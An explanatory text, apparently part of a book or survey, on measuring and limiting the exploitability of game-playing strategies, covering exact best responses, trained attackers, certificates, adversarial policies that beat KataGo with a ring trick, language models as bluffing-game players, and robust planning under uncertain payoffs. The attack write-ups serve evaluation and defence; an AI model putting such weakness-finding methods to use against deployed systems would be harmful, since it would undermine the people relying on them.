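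Suppose ten programs play rock-paper-scissors against each other, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Six always play rock, two always play paper and one always plays scissors. The tenth picks at random with equal probabilities, which is the equilibrium strategy.

| Program | Average score per round | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.56 | 1 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | −0.11 | 1 |
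| Always scissors | −0.44 | 1 |

The program that always plays paper finishes first because the tournament has many rock players, although any opponent who noticed the pattern could beat it every time with scissors. If five of the rock players switched to scissors, the paper program would fall from first place to last without playing any differently. Matches against the equilibrium program don't reveal this weakness either, because every program ties with that program on average.

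The same thing happens in less artificial games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used a standard learning method to train a program for Leduc poker, then matched it against a near-equilibrium strategy. The program lost only 30% as much as it would have lost to a best response, even though it was slightly more exploitable than a player who acts at random.

Results also depend on whether the opponents are looking for weaknesses. DeepNash, the earlier Stratego program, won 42 of its 50 counted games on a website in 2022. Sokota and colleagues point out that its opponents did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to probe for the weaknesses a program might have. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it won. The championship players were also stronger than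 the website players, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from probing.

Changing the opponents regularly helps. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models invent search methods for games. They replaced the benchmark opponent whenever the candidate methods had mastered it, because the methods could otherwise specialize in exploiting one opponent's flaws.

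A single loss can also be misleading evidence of a weakness. Obscuro, a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, sometimes loses in two moves to a queen it cannot see. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) lists the moves, and any beginner who played them would occasionally beat Obscuro. Obscuro randomizes its moves, and it presumably plays the ones that carry this small risk because the alternatives are worse on average.

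### Computing the exact worst case

The strongest test is to compute a best response to the strategy. In a long game, a program does this by working backwards from the end of the game tree. At each of the opponent's information sets, it picks the action that most lowers the tested strategy's expected payoff, weighting each hidden situation by how likely it is under that strategy.

Calculating a strategy's exact exploitability requires the complete rules of the game, the strategy's probabilities in every situation, and enough time to go through the whole game tree. If the calculation finds no weakness, the strategy has none in that game.

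Calculating exactly how exploitable a strategy is takes 30 millionths of a second in Leduc poker, is barely feasible in limit hold'em, and is infeasible in no-limit hold'em or Stratego. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released exact calculations for five large games and used them in more than 7,000 training runs. In these tests, specialised methods, including those based on CFR, did no better than ordinary self-play learning, which many researchers had believed fails in games with hidden information. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports exact figures for games more than 10,000 times the size of Leduc, but still relies on head-to-head matches for the largest games.

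Exact tests can also reveal when a theoretical guarantee no longer holds. Safe subgame solving, which re-solves the rest of a game during play, should never make a strategy more exploitable. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes applying it at every decision in Leduc and Goofspiel, then measuring the exploitability of the combined strategy. With the strongest starting strategies, exploitability seemed to rise slightly. The guarantee assumes that each solution has time to converge, but in these tests small errors at successive decisions added up.

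### Training an attacker

If a game is too large for an exact calculation, testers can train an opponent to beat the strategy. They keep the strategy fixed, so the opponent faces an ordinary learning problem. Timbers and colleagues gave their opponent the tested strategy's probabilities so that it could work out which hidden cards were likely. The opponent then searched ahead and learned from the results. The local best response test for poker programs works similarly, but uses a poker-specific rule of thumb instead of learning.

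A trained attacker $b$ gives a *lower bound* on exploitability, because a true best response would do at least as much damage:

$$e(\sigma_1)\ge v-u(\sigma_1,b)$$

An attacker that wins has found a real weakness, but when it fails, either the strategy is sound or the attacker may have learned badly. Timbers and colleagues tested their attacker in games where they knew the true exploitability. It found between 86% and nearly 100% of the exploitability in two toy games. In a simplified no-limit hold'em, it found 99% of what an opponent can win from a random player, compared with 65% for the local best response. It found only 69% against a player who always calls, even though such a player is about as easy to beat as any.

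In chess, Timbers and colleagues' attacker beat an early version of a program, but not versions that had trained for at least twice as long. They think it failed against the later versions because it lost every early game and had nothing to learn from. They therefore don't take the failure as proof that those versions were sound. The large-game experiments used 68 specialised processors for a day.

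Training an attacker against a strategy can reveal weaknesses that ordinary match results don't show. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) tested a program called Solly in a reduced version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about hidden digits. Solly won 48 of 100 two-player hands against veterans of Wall Street's high-stakes games and 55% of 1,000 hands against OpenAI's o3, a 2025 language model. An attacker trained against a frozen copy of Solly then won 56% of 1,000 hands. An attacker with a network four times the size did no better, so a much larger weakness is less likely but still possible.

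*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training attackers against policies that several self-play methods produced for the fighting game Street Fighter. Methods that train against varied opponents produced more robust policies, but the attackers eventually won more than half their games against every policy.

### Certificates

A *certificate* instead puts an upper limit on exploitability. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) shows how to produce one without exploring the whole game.

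1. The program explores part of the game tree. For each unexplored branch it records only the highest and lowest payoffs that could follow.
2. It solves this partial game twice, once assuming that every unexplored branch turns out as badly as possible for player 1, and once as well as possible.
3. It explores the branches that the two players would choose if each were optimistic about the unknown, then solves again.
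4. It stops when the two values are close enough.

If the values are $\alpha^*$ and $\beta^*$, the exploitabilities of the two players' cautious strategies add up to at most $\beta^*-\alpha^*$.

Suppose the defender of the two sites learns of a third and knows only that she would lose between 0 and 3 if it were attacked. Even if the loss is 3, the attacker does better at the first two sites, where he gains 3.33 on average. Both solutions give a loss of 3.33, so guarding the first site with probability 2/3 has zero exploitability, and she doesn't need to study the third site any further. If the loss at the third site could be as high as 4, the solutions would give losses of 4 and 3.33, so her exploitability would be at most 0.67.

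The method needs a simulator that gives the legal moves, the probabilities of chance events and correct limits on the payoffs. Zhang and Sandholm found an exact equilibrium in a version of Goofspiel with two million positions, and proved it correct after exploring 13% of them. They also solved a form of Leduc with unlimited raises, which make the game infinite, without looking past twelve raises in a row.

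Some games have no small certificate. In repeated matching pennies where only one player sees the other's past choices, for example, any accurate certificate must include almost the entire tree. If the gap between the two values stays wide, the program may not have explored enough, so a failed certificate is not evidence of a weakness. A successful certificate proves that any weakness is small, provided the payoff limits are right. If the third site is really worth 6, the defender's strategy has an exploitability of 1.71, not zero.

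### Beating superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker through games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could query a frozen copy of KataGo's network without limit but could not see the network's weights. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

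An attacking program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though amateurs can beat the attacker. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, and KataGo does not detect that the ring is about to be captured. The same attack worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the blind spot.

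| Defence | Attacker | KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
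| Nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

Tseng and colleagues treat a search of 64 as the threshold for superhuman play. The defences worked against the attacks used in training. The version with added positions never lost to the original attacker, and the nine-round defender lost only a few percent of games to earlier attackers. Newly trained attackers still beat both, usually with a slightly different ring, and the transformer also lost to ring attacks. A tester should therefore keep some attackers out of training, as Tseng and colleagues did, because a program's record against familiar attacks greatly overstates its safety.

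Self-play is the most likely cause. KataGo learned by playing copies of itself, so if the copies didn't build rings, it wouldn't have learned to judge them. Some idealised forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium, but these results show that a real program can become far better than any human without getting close to equilibrium.

Go is nonetheless imperfect evidence about equilibrium solvers. It has no hidden information, so KataGo doesn't need to randomize its moves, and its training does not aim at a mixed-strategy equilibrium. Exploitability in Go is also all or nothing, because an opponent who finds one winning line can use it to win every game, whereas a small mistake in poker usually loses only a small amount. In limit hold'em, a large game with hidden information, a solver has come very close to zero exploitability.

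That reassurance applies less to Ataraxos, the Stratego program, which also learned by self-play. Sokota and colleagues found that if they loosened its penalty for predictable play too quickly, it often became easy to exploit. When they removed the rule that keeps its search close to its network's usual moves, its rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it reached without search, because the search had overfitted to quirks of the network.

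Besides beating Niemeijer, the finished version of Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. But its opponents could not practise against a frozen copy millions of times, as KataGo's attackers did. The code is public and training was cheap, so training an adversary against Ataraxos would be a natural next test.

### Language models as players

Some language models now play these games well without special training. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated new betting games and solved 27 of them exactly. Five leading models broke even against the equilibrium strategy, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

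An easily exploited strategy can still break even against an equilibrium, as always playing rock does in rock-paper-scissors. The models rarely randomised, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer in the same situation. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated that a best response would gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from the leading models, but they assumed that the models played the equilibrium at their other decisions. An opponent who could exploit several predictable decisions together might gain more. Each match was also a single deal, so no opponent had time to learn a model's habits. If a company used one model in a thousand negotiations, the other parties would have time to learn them.

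Some of this predictability comes from the settings. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested three much smaller models in five games against four kinds of opponent, with the randomness in the models' output switched off. In 10 of the 38 combinations where the equilibrium player's action depends on the situation, the model always acted the same way. When they restored a little randomness, the number of combinations with constant behaviour fell from 16 to 5 in a wider set of 46.

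### Which game is the test about?

An exploitability figure applies only to the rules under which it was measured. Before the ring attack, Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, the attacker's hopeless stones still counted because KataGo had not captured them. Human players would have removed those stones and given KataGo the win, so the weakness largely disappears under human rules. Timbers and colleagues found a similar trick against their own Go program.

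For someone deploying a solver, the danger is usually that a strategy passes the test but is exploitable in the real game. An exact best response calculation gives the two-site defender's strategy an exploitability of zero, even if the real game has a third site or the attacker can see where the guard is. A longer calculation or a better attacker would not reveal either problem, because the tester searches only the modeled game, which includes neither. The poker program with only two bet sizes looked nearly perfect inside its model for the same reason.

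Researchers avoid this mistake when they have the true game. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, trained strategies partly in a learned model and measured their exploitability in the original game. Kubíček and Lisý replaced the true game with learned parts one at a time, first the grouping of situations, then the rules of play and then the estimated values, which shows which part of a model weakens the strategy.

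A port's defender has no exact computer model of the real game. Holeček and Lisý note that researchers speed up simulators for cyber defence by simplifying the attacker, the defender or the network. They also note that one dogfight simulator gives each aircraft information from beyond the range of its own sensors. Tests run in the same simulator contain the same simplifications.

### Testing outside the model

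One remedy is to let a red team use moves the model doesn't list. This also gives only a lower bound on exploitability, but in a game much closer to the real one. The Pentagon requires planning software to beat expert red teams, but that doesn't provide this test if the teams must play inside the simulator.

In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover US government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. A patrol model that assumed checkpoints stop most weapons would have been badly wrong, and solving the model more accurately would not have revealed the error.

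Red teams are cheap in board games. Niemeijer earned \$1,300 for three weeks of playing against Ataraxos. Testing a port's defenses is harder because it requires permission, safety measures and people with an attacker's skills, and a team can try only a handful of attacks. If those all fail, the defender has still learned little about the attacks nobody tried.

Testers can also remove some of the defender's own moves in software. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary blocked some of the moves that self-play agents had trained with. Targeted blocking did 2.2 times as much damage as random blocking in a small version of Leduc poker, and 4.8 times as much in a version with about 100 times as many states. The agents did not recover with more training. These were learning agents in toy games, but the first patrol schedules on the Los Angeles metro failed for a similar reason, when delays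 stopped officers from following them.

A second team can also build its own simulator without seeing the first, then run the computed strategy in it. If the second team lists the third site, the defender's loss of 6 shows up immediately. A second description helps even with simple games. Shadarevian and colleagues compared their generated rulebooks with the software that ran the games and found that 12 rulebooks were wrong about when a hidden cost was deducted. Kingston and colleagues used the same code for the solver and the players so that differences in the rules could not affect their scores. Sharing code was right for comparing models, but it would hide the errors that a deployer needs to find.

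Teams that work independently often make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would predict. Two combat simulators built from the same intelligence reports would probably share even more errors. A second simulator may also cost as much as the first, and when the two disagree, someone still has to find out which is wrong.

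Replaying historical cases is cheaper where good records exist. It works best as a check on the list of moves, because a tester can go through past attacks and ask whether the model allows each one. Suppose 30 past attacks all fit. If one attack in ten really used an unlisted move, the chance of seeing none in 30 would be

$$0.9^{30}\approx0.04$$

Even if the model covers all 30 attacks on record, that only makes it unlikely that more than a tenth of attacks fall outside it. Monitoring after deployment can lengthen the record, but the calculation holds only if future attackers choose their methods as past ones did. An attacker who has studied the patrols may look for a method that nobody has used.

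Replay is much weaker as a forecast of results, because past opponents were responding to a different strategy. Finance has the best data on this. In 2016 researchers at Quantopian, an online trading platform, compared how 888 trading strategies performed on historical prices and on later ones. A common measure of historical performance explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more often a designer had tested a strategy on the historical prices, the further its later performance tended to fall short. A planner who keeps adjusting a game model until it handles every historical case can expect the same problem, and should hold back some cases to test the finished model.

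## Strategies that allow for a wrong model

Testing usually leaves some doubt about the game model, but the defender still has to choose a patrol schedule. Suppose her experts agree that the first site is worth 10 but value the second at anywhere from 5 to 8. She could pick one number and hope it is right, or she could give the solver the whole range and use it to find a strategy that does reasonably well across that range.

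### Stating the doubt as an optimization problem

Let $u$ be one possible set of payoffs for player 1, and $U$ the set of all those she thinks possible. In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi proposed treating such doubt as a chance event. Nature draws the payoffs from a known probability distribution $P$, called the *prior*, and the players then play. Player 1 solves

$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2}\;\mathbb{E}_{u\sim P}\,[u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)]$$

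If every value from 5 to 8 is equally likely for the second site and the attacker knows no more than the defender, only the average of 6.5 matters. The defender then guards the first site with probability 0.606 and loses at most 3.94 on average. If the attacker knows the true value, he can choose his site accordingly. The defender's best probability then rises to 0.615 and her average loss to 4.16.

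Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas dropped the probabilities in 2006. In their *robust games*, players know only that the payoffs belong to some set, and each player prepares for the worst member of it:

$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{u\in U}\min_{\sigma_2}\;u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

In a zero-sum game where each payoff has its own separate range, this is no harder than solving the original game. The solver sets each of the player's payoffs to the bottom of its range. Here that means valuing the second site at 8, which gives a probability of 0.556 and a loss of at most 4.44.

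*Minimax regret* compares the strategy with what the player could have achieved had she known the payoffs. With $v(u)$ for the value of the game under payoffs $u$, and $g_u(\sigma_1)$ for the strategy's guaranteed value under them, she solves

$$\min_{\sigma_1}\max_{u\in U}\;[v(u)-g_u(\sigma_1)]$$

The defender's regret is largest at one end of the range or the other. If the second site is worth 5, her regret is $10(1-p)-3.33$, and if it is worth 8, her regret is $8p-4.44$. Both are 0.49 at $p=0.617$. This calculation is harder in a large game because the benchmark $v(u)$ changes with the payoffs.

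*Distributionally robust* methods lie between a prior and the worst case. The player names a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible priors and prepares for the worst of them:

$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\min_{\sigma_2}\;\mathbb{E}_{u\sim P}\,[u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)]$$

*Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) presents this model as a generalization of the earlier ones. It reduces to Harsanyi's model if $\mathcal{P}$ contains one prior, and to the worst-case model if $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution over $U$. A defender who trusts her experts' estimates only enough to say that the average is between 6 and 7 would solve the game using an average of 7.

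The last approach changes how the player judges an uncertain result. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, uses *entropic utility*, which replaces the average of a random payoff $X$ with

$$\rho_\theta(X)=-\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}\,[e^{-\theta X}]$$

A larger $\theta$ gives bad results more weight. The same number results if nature can replace the prior with a more pessimistic one but incurs a penalty of $1/\theta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, the same measure that keeps piKL close to human play. When $\theta$ is near zero, the defender essentially uses the original prior, and as $\theta$ grows, she comes closer to planning for the worst case.

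The table gives each solution for the two-site game. The prior and risk-averse rows assume that all values from 5 to 8 are equally likely and that the attacker doesn't know the true one.

| Method | Probability of guarding first site | Highest average loss if second site is worth 5 | If it is worth 8 | Given up if 5 was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the original 5 | 0.667 | 3.33 | 5.33 | 0 |
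| Minimax regret | 0.617 | 3.83 | 4.94 | 0.49 |
| Prior | 0.606 | 3.94 | 4.85 | 0.61 |
| Risk-averse, $\theta=1$ | 0.598 | 4.02 | 4.78 | 0.69 |
| Set of priors, average 6 to 7 | 0.588 | 4.12 | 4.71 | 0.78 |
| Worst case | 0.556 | 4.44 | 4.44 | 1.11 |

Worst-case planning gives the defender a regret of 1.11 if the original 5 was right, which is larger than the regret of 0.89 she gets from trusting the 5 if the true value was 8. Worst-case planning makes sense if she can't tolerate a loss above 4.44 or needs a forecast that will hold. If she only wants to avoid a bad mistake in either direction, 0.617 is better.

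The choice of method can matter far more than this. In the border crisis where war lowers each side's payoff by 1,000, worst-case planning led Blue to start the war, but minimax regret favors waiting. If Blue waits and Red strikes, Blue's regret is only 4, because striking too would hardly have helped. If Blue strikes and Red would have waited, its regret is 996. Minimax regret therefore has Blue wait with probability 0.996, and a government that won't leave war to a random draw would wait.

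### Uncertain payoffs in larger games

*Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (Leni, Levine and Quigley, 2019) combines Harsanyi's idea with CFR. Their program adds one chance event at the start of the game tree to draw all the uncertain payoffs, then runs CFR as usual. The payoffs can follow any distribution, including one in which errors at different places are correlated. In one example, a convoy chooses among four routes, an attacker can booby-trap one junction, and the planner has only a probability distribution for the damage at each junction.

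The extra computation is modest. As in ordinary CFR, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the upper bound on the error, although Leni and colleagues warn that random sampling may require more rounds.

They also argue that solving a game with average payoffs can mislead, because it hides how much the results could vary. Keeping the full distribution lets a planner report that variation, but it doesn't make the strategy more cautious. Neither player sees which payoffs are drawn, and CFR maximizes average payoffs, so the equilibria are the same as if the planner had replaced each uncertain payoff with its average. A planner who wants caution has to use one of the other formulations.

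In a Stackelberg game the leader may know her own payoffs but not the follower's. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2018), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, let each of the follower's payoffs lie anywhere in an interval. The leader solves

$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{u_2\in U}\;\max_{\sigma_2\in BR(\sigma_1,u_2)}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

where $BR(\sigma_1,u_2)$ is the set of the follower's best responses if his payoffs are $u_2$. The solver works out the lowest and highest value that each of the follower's actions could have for him. It rules out an action if even its highest value is no better than the lowest value of some other action. The leader then prepares for whichever remaining action hurts her most.

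They wrote this as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. The program grows no faster with the size of the game than the version without uncertainty, but it can take much longer to solve. In a patrol game with 194,105 positions, the running time rose from 40 seconds with exact payoffs to as much as 27 minutes with payoff intervals. A poker game with only 199 positions took up to ten minutes, and both games were vastly smaller than Libratus's.

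Kroer and colleagues also tested the strategies against followers whose payoffs differed from the model's. The leader moves two patrols around a small network and scores 1 for catching the follower, an intruder trying to reach one of three exits worth 3, 5 and 10 to him. The table shows the leader's worst score when the exits' real values differ from the model's by up to 1 or 2. Errors of up to 3 gave the same results as errors of up to 2.

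| Width of interval | Forecast score | Worst score, errors up to 1 | Worst score, errors up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.842 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 0.758 | 0.616 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 40 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Without an interval, the forecast was far too optimistic. An interval of width 4, which allows for errors of 2 in either direction, kept the score at 0.667 throughout. But the leader who allowed for errors of 1 and met errors of 2 scored 0.417, less than the leader who allowed for none. This is probably because a robust optimum tends to lie at the edge of the range it protects against, much as an ordinary Stackelberg optimum lies on a tie. An error slightly outside the range can send the attacker to the wrong place.

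Patrol models can also be wrong about whether guards carry out the schedule and what the attacker sees. *Addressing Execution and Observation Error in Security Games* (Jain, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes a solver called RECON that takes a limit on each kind of error and computes a strategy for the worst combination within those limits. In an example with five targets and one guard, the defender could get a payoff of −0.31 if there were no errors. She could guarantee only −0.49 if the attacker might misjudge each target's coverage by 0.02, and only −0.60 if the coverage itself might be off by 0.02. Execution errors are worse because they change both which target looks attractive and how well the guard protects it.

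RECON's two limits set how cautious its strategy is. With both at zero, it returns the ordinary Stackelberg strategy. If the attacker's observations could be completely wrong, it returns the strategy with the highest guaranteed value, which is −2.31 in this game. Jain and colleagues note that overestimating an error can also hurt the defender. In the same game, raising COBRA's allowance for the attacker's mistakes from 2 to 3 lowered the defender's expected payoff from −1.38 to −2.07.

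A more general version, which Sinha attributes to Gan and colleagues, protects the leader against any nearly optimal response by the follower, whatever the reason for the mistake. An ordinary Stackelberg strategy for a payoff table is quick to compute, but Gan and colleagues proved that the robust one is hard in general even to approximate closely. Sinha proved that even approximating the risk-based version is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Programs can still handle moderate sizes. Using the risk-based method on data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, Sinha found that more risk-averse poachers spread their attacks over more targets, which changed the best patrols.

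### Betting on a model of the opponent

A player may know the payoffs and still be unsure how her opponent plays. An equilibrium strategy is safe but ignores his habits, while a best response to a model of him can fail badly if the model is wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise called the *restricted Nash response*. The solver imagines a hidden coin toss at the start of each hand. With probability $t$ the opponent has to follow the model $\hat\sigma_2$, and otherwise he can play as he likes. The player's strategy solves

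$$\max_{\sigma_1}\;\Big[t\,u(\sigma_1,\hat\sigma_2)+(1-t)\min_{\sigma_2}u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\Big]$$

With $t=0$ this is the equilibrium strategy, and with $t=1$ it is a best response to the model. CFR can compute it with a small change to the game.

If the restricted response has an exploitability of $\varepsilon$ in the game model, no strategy with an exploitability of $\varepsilon$ or less can earn more against the modelled opponent. Such a strategy would have a higher first term and at least as high a second term, so the solver would have chosen it instead.

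In the two-site game with the original payoffs, suppose a model predicts that the attacker always goes for the first site. A defender willing to risk an extra 0.5 in the worst case can guard that site with probability 0.767. Her average loss falls from 3.33 to 2.33 if the prediction is right and rises to 3.83 if the attacker always chooses the second site. The weight $t$ is a crude control in such a small game, because the best strategy guards the first site with probability 2/3 while $t$ is below 1/3 and with probability 1 when $t$ is above it. Poker has many more decisions, so the strategy changes more gradually with $t$.

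Johanson and colleagues tested the idea in limit hold'em. They built models of seven poker programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed a best response and a restricted response to each. They chose $t$ so that each restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The table shows how much the responses to four of the seven programs won, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. It gives their winnings against the target program and their average winnings against all eight programs in the test.

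| Target program | Best response, against target | Best response, average | Restricted response, against target | Restricted response, average | Near-equilibrium, against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |

The best responses were very fragile. A60 is a weak program that an opponent can beat by more than 2,000, yet every best response computed against a different program lost to A60. The restricted responses kept much of the profit against their targets and mostly did well against other programs.

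The restricted responses were not clearly better for a player who doesn't know which opponent she will face. The near-equilibrium program averaged 56, and only four of the seven restricted responses averaged more. The advantage came from choosing among them during play. In matches of 1,000 hands against two opponents from independent teams, an adaptive program that switched among four restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program. When the adaptive program used ordinary best responses instead, it did poorly against both opponents.

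The exploitability of 100 applies to a reduced game model that merges similar hands, and Johanson and colleagues warn that the figure for full poker may differ. The restricted response also relies equally on every part of the model, including parts based on very few observations. Johanson and Bowling (2009) addressed this in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* by setting the weight separately at each information set, so that the program can rely on the model more where it has more data.

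### Risking only what the opponent has given away

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) proposes a stricter rule. A player in a repeated game can deviate from equilibrium and still keep her overall guarantee if she risks only what her opponent's mistakes have already given her.

If there is a third site worth 1, the equilibrium defender never guards it. An attacker who hits it takes 1 from her when he could have expected 3.33, so his mistake saves her 2.33. The next day she can put the guard at the first site, where she thinks he will attack. At worst he attacks the second and she loses 5, which is 1.67 more than the equilibrium loss. Her total loss is then 6, still below 6.67, the most she can expect to lose over two days with the equilibrium strategy.

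The defender can count only gains that come from the attacker's mistakes, not from luck. If he attacks the first site on a day when the guard happens to be there, she loses nothing that day, but the attack adds nothing to what she can risk on exploiting him, because her average loss from an attack there is still 3.33. In rock-paper-scissors, no move is a mistake against the equilibrium strategy, so the rule never allows exploitation.

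The rule also requires an equilibrium to measure against. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) points out that players of games as large as no-limit hold'em have only approximate equilibria, and replaces the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the player's actual strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar standard called *adaptation safety*, which requires the new strategy to be no more exploitable than the blueprint it replaces.

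A strategy can do much better than the blueprint against a particular opponent without being more exploitable. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors blueprint plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the opponent always plays scissors. The blueprint loses 1/4 per round on average. Changing the probabilities to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 wins 1/4 per round on average, with the same exploitability.

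Ge and colleagues built this standard into OX-Search, which re-solves the rest of the game during play. Much like the safe subgame solving in Libratus, it requires that the new strategy not let the opponent gain with any hand he might hold. Among the strategies that meet this requirement, OX-Search looks for the one that gains most against the hands he probably holds. A bad model can therefore make the strategy less profitable, but it can't make it more exploitable if OX-Search solves the problem accurately.

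In Leduc and a larger game called Flop Hold'em, OX-Search was less exploitable than the blueprint even when its model of the opponent's hands was badly wrong. A version of the restricted Nash response adapted for search became more exploitable as the model got worse. In Leduc, however, the restricted Nash response won more than OX-Search when the model was nearly right, so OX-Search gave up some winnings for its safety. OX-Search also uses less information, since it models only which hands the opponent holds and not what the opponent will do next.

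Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, found that existing robust responses don't work when simply combined with a search that looks only a few moves ahead, so they had to design a new method. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* describes another method, which moves gradually between safety and exploitation and limits how exploitable the resulting strategy can be.

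In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) check each strategy directly instead of assessing whether the model is good.

1. The program counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. It treats a habit as real only when the data rule out near-equilibrium play.
2. It builds a cautious model using the smallest deviation that fits the data.
3. It computes restricted responses to that model with different weights.
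4. Before playing one, it computes an exact best response to it. If the exploitability is above a set budget, the program discards that response.

The trade-off between profit and exploitability can be very favourable. Against one opponent who called too often, a restricted response earned 46% of a best response's profit and was only 6% as exploitable. Against an opponent close to equilibrium, it could gain almost nothing within the budget.

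Over 800 hands against each of 24 Leduc opponents, the full program won 0.21 chips per hand more than an equilibrium strategy would have. Perfect knowledge of the opponents would have added 1.17. The program's exploitability never exceeded its budget of 0.15. A simpler program used the same model but chose with equal probability each hand between the equilibrium strategy and a best response. It gained slightly more, 0.23 chips per hand, but its exploitability reached 2.04, more than 13 times the budget.

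The check also protected the program from deception. One opponent pretended to have a weakness and then switched to a best response. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand to this trick, compared with 1.25 for a version without a budget.

Each check took about three thousandths of a second, compared with more than six seconds to compute the response. The check is this fast only because Leduc is tiny. In no-limit hold'em, a program would need some other upper limit on exploitability, such as a certificate.

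Collecting evidence took longer. Against 12 opponents that made small mistakes spread over many decisions, a version of the program with a more sensitive detector confirmed a weakness in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls the success of opponent modelling in such games so far "quite limited". Like the models of attackers in security games, these methods therefore suit repeated offences such as fare evasion better than a single attack on a port.

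### The range is also a model

The main objection to all these methods is that the range, prior or budget is itself part of a model, and somebody has to guess it. *Distributionally Robust Games* (2017) notes that in worst-case methods the choice of uncertainty set remains an important modelling decision. The objection also applies to sets of possible opponent strategies, such as the one behind the guarantee in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*. That guarantee holds only with high probability, because the opponent's true strategy may lie outside the set.

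The next table shows how the defender who planned for 5 to 8 fares when the truth is something else. In the last row, the first two sites have their original values of 10 and 5.

| Real game | Lowest achievable loss | Loss if she trusted 5 | Loss if she planned for 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second site worth 12 | 5.45 | 8.00 | 6.67 |
| Second site worth 2 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 4.44 |
| A third site, worth 6 | 4.29 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

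A hedge can help even outside its range if the error lies in the direction she expected, but it makes things worse if the error lies in the other direction. It does nothing about the missing site.

Defenders of these methods can reply that every plan assumes something about the payoffs, and that a range makes the assumption easier to see. A port manager who would accept a table of single numbers without question can say whether the second site could be worth more than 8. The range also gives firm protection against the errors it covers. The $2\tau$ bound only describes how much damage a payoff error could do to a strategy chosen without considering it, whereas these methods choose the strategy to reduce that damage.

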